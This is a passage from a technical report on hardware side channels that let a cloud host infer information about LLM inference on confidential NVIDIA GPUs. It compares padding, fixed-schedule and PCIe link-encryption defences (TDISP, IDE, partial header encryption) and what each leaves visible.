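The buffer lets Visor send fewer pictures than the busiest frame would need. In the test videos, no frame had more than five objects worth classifying, and nearly all had fewer than three. Visor took five pictures from each frame, including dummies, but sent only two or three to the GPU. Poddar and colleagues set this rate at about twice the average number of objects per frame. A host that knew this rule could estimate that average, but not what happened in a particular frame.

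The full Visor system, which also hides the CPU's memory accesses, cut frames processed per second by a factor of 2 to 6. Most of the slowdown came from the CPU with small neural networks, while with large ones the GPU was the bottleneck and the slowdown depended on how many dummies it had to classify. PCIe traffic stayed below 70 MB/s, so the link's capacity was not a problem. The main tests used a GTX 780, a consumer GPU from 2013, so the results are weak evidence about speed in NVIDIA's confidential mode.

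The protection also depends on choosing a good upper limit. Someone who can influence what the camera sees could put more objects in view than Visor allows for, causing it to miss some. Poddar and colleagues suggest processing such frames separately, but this would show the host which frames were unusually full. Their guarantee also excludes timing attacks, which Telekine is mainly designed to prevent.

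### What the defences would cost on Blackwell

Dummy transfers take more time in confidential mode than on the GPUs in these experiments. Yin and Wang estimate that each copy to a Blackwell GPU takes about 330 microseconds to set up. In that time, the link could carry about 3.7 MB at its sustained rate. A defence should therefore pad existing transfers where possible rather than add new ones.

The 330-microsecond figure is probably too high for many copies. Yin and Wang inferred it from timings inside the VM and did not trace the driver. In the same study, copies into memory the program had already allocated took only 31 microseconds on average, and 32-byte copies from the GPU took about 40. A dummy copy that reused the same memory each time might take closer to 31 or 40 microseconds.

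With an overhead of 330 microseconds per copy, Telekine's two copies every 30 milliseconds would take up about 2% of the time, not counting the time to transfer the data. One copy per millisecond would take up 33%, or about 3% at the lower overhead. Copies within one CUDA context cannot overlap in confidential mode, so each dummy copy could also delay a real one.

| Measure | What it hides | What still shows | Main cost |
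|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Exact sizes | The bucket, and the timing | Under 1 µs for a few kilobytes, but much more if the GPU processes the padding |
| Encrypting queue metadata | Pointers and sequence numbers | When and where the bytes change | Not measured |
| Constant-time handling | Differences in duration | How often the operation runs | Every operation takes as long as the slowest |
| Random noise | Small differences seen once | Differences that repeat | Extra delay or data each time |
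| Fixed schedule | Number, size and timing of real transfers | The schedule and total running time | Roughly 31–330 µs per dummy copy, plus delays |

Khan, Asad and Grunseid also found that each operation the CPU requests on a B200 has a fixed overhead, which larger batches spread over more work. They put the slowdown from confidential mode at only 1–3% in a well-configured server, so a dense schedule of dummy copies could easily slow the server more than confidential mode does.

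Some protective changes could save time. To speed up vLLM, Yin and Wang merged two of the small copies it makes at each step, which cut the time per token by about 1 millisecond. A server that packed all its small arrays into one block of constant size would also hide their individual lengths.

### What customers can do now, and what needs NVIDIA

A customer who runs open-source serving software can already change how it uses the GPU. The change that adds the least overhead is to send every array at its maximum length. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, an array of four-byte identifiers would always take up 32,768 bytes, which adds about 3 microseconds at most. The server could also return 256 token slots (1,024 bytes) at every step, however many requests were running.

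Padding transfers to a constant size would hide the batch size from a host that reads their lengths, but the host could still infer a long prompt from a longer inference step. The customer could make step durations more similar by limiting how many prompt tokens each step processes and filling empty batch slots with dummy requests. If the server kept running steps when nobody was using it, the host could no longer count the tokens in a lone user's reply. A customer who rents the whole GPU already pays for idle time, so the main drawbacks would be electricity use and slower replies to real requests.

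Customers can also turn off features that make traffic depend on the text, such as prefix caching, speculative decoding and moving the KV cache to main memory, but they lose the time or memory those features save. Keeping all the weights on the GPU prevents repeated transfers that reveal layer sizes. No one has published a test of any of these changes against a host watching a GPU in confidential mode, and customers would still have to protect network traffic separately.

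A complete fixed schedule is harder to build without NVIDIA's help. A program can request copies on a timer and launch empty kernels, but CUDA controls which commands are written and when completion is signalled. According to Hunt and colleagues, the GPU itself must hide when kernels finish, accept launches that do nothing, and take commands from its queue at a steady rate even during a long kernel. Confidential mode already meets another of their requirements by turning off performance counters.

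Hunt and colleagues chose AMD partly because its GPU software was open source. NVIDIA has since published its kernel drivers, so outsiders could in principle change how the driver pads its calls to the GSP. The GSP firmware and CUDA are still closed, so only NVIDIA can add support for encrypted headers at both ends or let programs control the size and timing of each message. Encrypting the PCIe link would not by itself make the traffic regular.

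Telekine and Visor are research prototypes, and none of these studies mentions a commercial product that applies such defences between a confidential VM and an NVIDIA GPU. The closest feature in current serving software is vLLM's batch padding for CUDA graphs, which is meant to improve speed and probably doesn't hide the number of requests.

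## PCIe link encryption and what it leaves visible

Chip makers are changing their hardware so that a GPU can read a confidential VM's private memory directly, without a bounce buffer. This relies on two standards from PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCIe. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a VM checks a device and admits it to the VM's trusted domain, the set of components allowed to handle its secrets. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the packets between the processor and the device.

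Direct access would hide much of what a hypervisor can learn by watching shared memory. An attacker with a hardware analyser on the link would lose much less information and might even gain some. Nobody appears to have measured either effect on an NVIDIA GPU, so the evidence comes from design documents and calculations.

### How the VM admits a GPU

The hypervisor chooses which GPU to give a VM, so the VM needs a way to check that the GPU is genuine without trusting the hypervisor. TDISP puts one trusted security manager on the host and another on the GPU. Intel's host manager is the TDX module, which is software that the processor protects from the hypervisor. AMD's is a separate security processor on the same chip as the CPU.

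Intel (2022), in *Software Enabling for Intel TDX in Support of TEE-I/O*, describes the sequence:

1. The two managers open an encrypted session. The host's manager collects the GPU's certificate and measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware.
2. The TDX module generates temporary IDE keys. It loads them into the root port, the processor's end of the PCIe connection, and sends them to the GPU through the encrypted session.
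3. The hypervisor configures the GPU and asks the TDX module to lock that configuration.
4. The VM checks the certificate, the measurements and a report of the configuration. It also confirms with the TDX module that the session and keys are the right ones.
5. The VM accepts the GPU's access to its memory, and the GPU starts work.

Without the lock, the hypervisor could change the GPU's settings after the VM had checked them. If a setting that affects security changes later, the GPU enters an error state and must not expose the VM's data.

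The hypervisor still carries the setup messages but cannot read or forge them. *AMD SEV-TIO* (AMD, 2023) adds that the hypervisor may take the device back at any time. The host can therefore detect when a VM starts and stops using a GPU, but this information was already available to it.

### The tensor's path without a bounce buffer

The clinic's photograph, a tensor of 602,112 bytes, now stays in private memory until the GPU fetches it. The driver gives the GPU the tensor's address and writes to the doorbell. The GPU then sends read requests, each carrying a T bit to show that it comes from a trusted environment. The IOMMU, which translates and checks the addresses devices use, confirms that this GPU may read this VM's memory.

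The processor then decrypts the data from memory, and the root port encrypts it again with the IDE key. The GPU decrypts it on arrival. If each reply carried 256 bytes, the tensor would cross in 2,352 packets. The GPU writes the 40 bytes of scores directly into private memory. No software on the CPU encrypts or decrypts the data in either transfer.

The packets may pass through PCIe switches. Intel treats the switches as untrusted, so its design uses a form of IDE in which only the root port and the device hold the keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that any switch on the route must still support forwarding IDE packets.

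Shared memory no longer holds the tensor's ciphertext, so the hypervisor cannot measure it there. NVIDIA could also hide the queue headers, pointers and semaphores that Gu and colleagues found readable on the H100, but only by moving them into private memory. Intel's *TEE-IO Device Guide* (2023) allows a trusted device to use shared memory as well, so the hypervisor would still have access to any old queues that a driver left there.

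Trapping doorbell writes should also become harder. The GPU's protected registers become part of the VM's private address space, and on AMD processors the VM gets an exception if the hypervisor changes the ownership record for one of those pages. The hypervisor could still interfere, but the VM might detect it.

### What an analyser can still read

Cadence, which makes chip-design tools, explains that IDE encrypts only a packet's data but authenticates the whole packet. The header therefore stays readable, but any change to it can be detected. Switches need part of the header to route the packet.

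| Header field | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Type | Whether the packet is a read, a write or a reply |
| Length | The amount of data, in four-byte words |
| Address | Which memory or register the packet is for |
| Byte enables | Which bytes count in the first and last words |
| Requester and tag | Which device asked, and which reply answers which request |

With IDE enabled, an analyser can still record the size, time and direction of every transfer. It can probably count doorbell writes too, since each one crosses the link as a small write to a known register. IDE would encrypt the queue headers, memory-clearing commands and SEC2 semaphores that cross the link in plaintext without it.

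Addresses may reveal more with direct access than with a bounce buffer, because they point to the tensor's own location in private memory instead of shared pages that the driver may reuse for successive tensors. Intel's 2022 paper requires confidentiality for the data, but only protection against tampering and replay for information about a transfer, such as its address.

Visible addresses could matter for a language model that divides its layers into experts and keeps some of them in main memory. Experts of the same size look alike when they pass through a bounce buffer, but with direct access each would have its own address. An attacker with an analyser could then see when the server fetched the same expert again. By sending their own prompts, they might also learn which kinds of text trigger that expert.

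Stored KV-cache blocks have a similar problem. Two reads from the same address, with no write in between, could suggest that two prompts began with the same text. Both examples follow from the packet format, but no published work has tested either, and both assume that the server does not move the data.

### Partial header encryption

PCIe 6.0 added an option to encrypt part of the header, which Intel's device guide describes as a way to reduce exposure to side-channel attacks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Partial Header Encryption In Integrity And Data Encryption For PCIe* lists four modes. Each mode hides the byte enables, where present, and the lower part of the address. The values in the last column below are calculated.

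| Mode | Hidden address bits | An observer can still place the address within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 17 | 256 KiB |
| 2 | 2 to 25 | 64 MiB |
| 3 | 2 to 33 | 16 GiB |
| 4 | 2 to 41 | 4 TiB |

If each expert takes up 100 MB, an observer could still narrow each read in mode 2 to a region smaller than one expert, and so could usually tell experts apart. In mode 3, more than 170 experts would fit in one region, so the observer would learn very little from the address.

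Hiding the byte enables conceals much less. The length field counts whole words, so a write of ten words could contain anything from 34 to 40 bytes. An observer might be slightly unsure of the size of the clinic's 40 bytes of scores, but a few bytes make no difference for a 117 MB weight matrix. The length, packet type and timing stay visible in every mode.

Both ends of the connection must support the option. According to Intel's February 2023 guide, hosts using TDX Connect, Intel's version of trusted device access, do not support it, and devices must leave it off. Later processors may support it.

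### What the standards promise

The TDISP specification, as Intel summarises it, requires a device to keep the VM's data, code and execution state confidential and to protect them from modification. It does not require protection against denial of service. For IDE, *Overcoming Verification Hurdles in IDE and TDISP Systems* (Manocha, 2025) lists confidentiality, integrity and protection against replayed packets. IDE is meant to protect against attackers such as malicious switches and interposers, which are devices inserted into the connection.

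PCIe link encryption does not aim to hide the number, length or timing of packets. AMD writes that an attacker on the PCIe connection will see only ciphertext, which is true of the data but not of the headers. AMD is more careful about the host, and says only that direct access "limits the ability of host software to observe device-guest traffic". Partial header encryption comes closest to a defence against traffic analysis, but it covers only two fields.

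CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, describes three weaknesses in the IDE specification that could lead a receiver to accept stale or incorrect data, which IDE is meant to prevent. They don't help an attacker who only watches traffic, because exploiting them requires manipulating it. PCI-SIG has issued a draft change to the specification in response.

### How far deployment has got

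Processor support became available before the complete system did. AMD lists trusted device access as a feature of its EPYC 9005 processors, and Intel includes it in version 2.0 of TDX. The GPU, its driver, the hypervisor and the VM's operating system must also support it.

Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026. Gu and colleagues report that further parts were due in later versions. In a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, AMD engineer Kardashevskiy (2025) described the company's contribution as a first phase. This phase sets up the secure session with a device and manages the IDE keys.

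That is not enough for a GPU to read private memory. A separate patch from Kardashevskiy covers the VM's side, where the VM locks the device, checks its report and accepts it. Intel was also still working on its software in early 2026, and its February draft of the *TDX Guest Hypervisor Communication Interface 2.0 extension* (2026) is marked as a work in progress.

NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper describes bounce buffers and direct access as two ways to connect a confidential GPU. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used bounce buffers with driver version 590, as did B200s with version 595. It is unclear whether any later driver had switched to direct access by December 2026.

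### What would remain after full adoption

The table assumes that NVIDIA moves all its queues into private memory and that partial header encryption is off. Its entries are inferences from the design.

| Signal | Hypervisor without link access | Attacker with an analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each transfer | Mostly lost | Remains, to within a few bytes |
| Total traffic over time | Probably remains | Remains |
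| Time of each transfer | Mostly lost | Remains |
| Doorbell writes | Harder to observe unnoticed | Probably remain |
| Contents of queues and semaphores | Lost | Lost |
| Addresses in private memory | Probably lost | Newly visible |

The hypervisor can probably still learn the most about the link from the processor's PCIe byte counters, since encryption doesn't reduce the amount of traffic. These might show a model loading or a large KV-cache transfer. They would do little to help find the 512 bytes that a server returns for a batch of 128 requests, because the counts would include other traffic. Direct access could also let copies overlap again, which would make the totals harder to interpret.

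Interrupts may also reveal information to the host. Intel's 2023 guide says that TDX Connect hosts do not support trusted interrupts, so a GPU has to send ordinary ones, which the host can probably still count and time. AMD lets the host control one set of the IOMMU's page tables, and some IOMMUs can mark a table entry when a device writes to the page. If that feature worked for trusted devices, the host could learn which private pages the GPU had changed, but AMD's paper doesn't address this.

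Direct access also does not change the VM's network traffic or CPU use. The host could still measure the timing of encrypted replies to users. Attacks such as TDXRay, which recovers prompts while the CPU converts them to tokens, would not depend on how the GPU fetches its data.

A provider using a PCIe analyser could still make most of the size calculations for weights, token arrays and KV caches. But installing an analyser takes equipment and physical work on each machine, while a hypervisor can run the same monitoring software on thousands of servers. Direct access would therefore make routine, large-scale observation much harder, but would do little against a provider determined to watch one particular customer.

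Song and colleagues' attack from a second GPU failed against an ordinary bounce buffer, but its signal grew stronger as the victim used more memory pages. If direct access spread a GPU's writes over many private pages, the attack could work again for a neighbouring customer.
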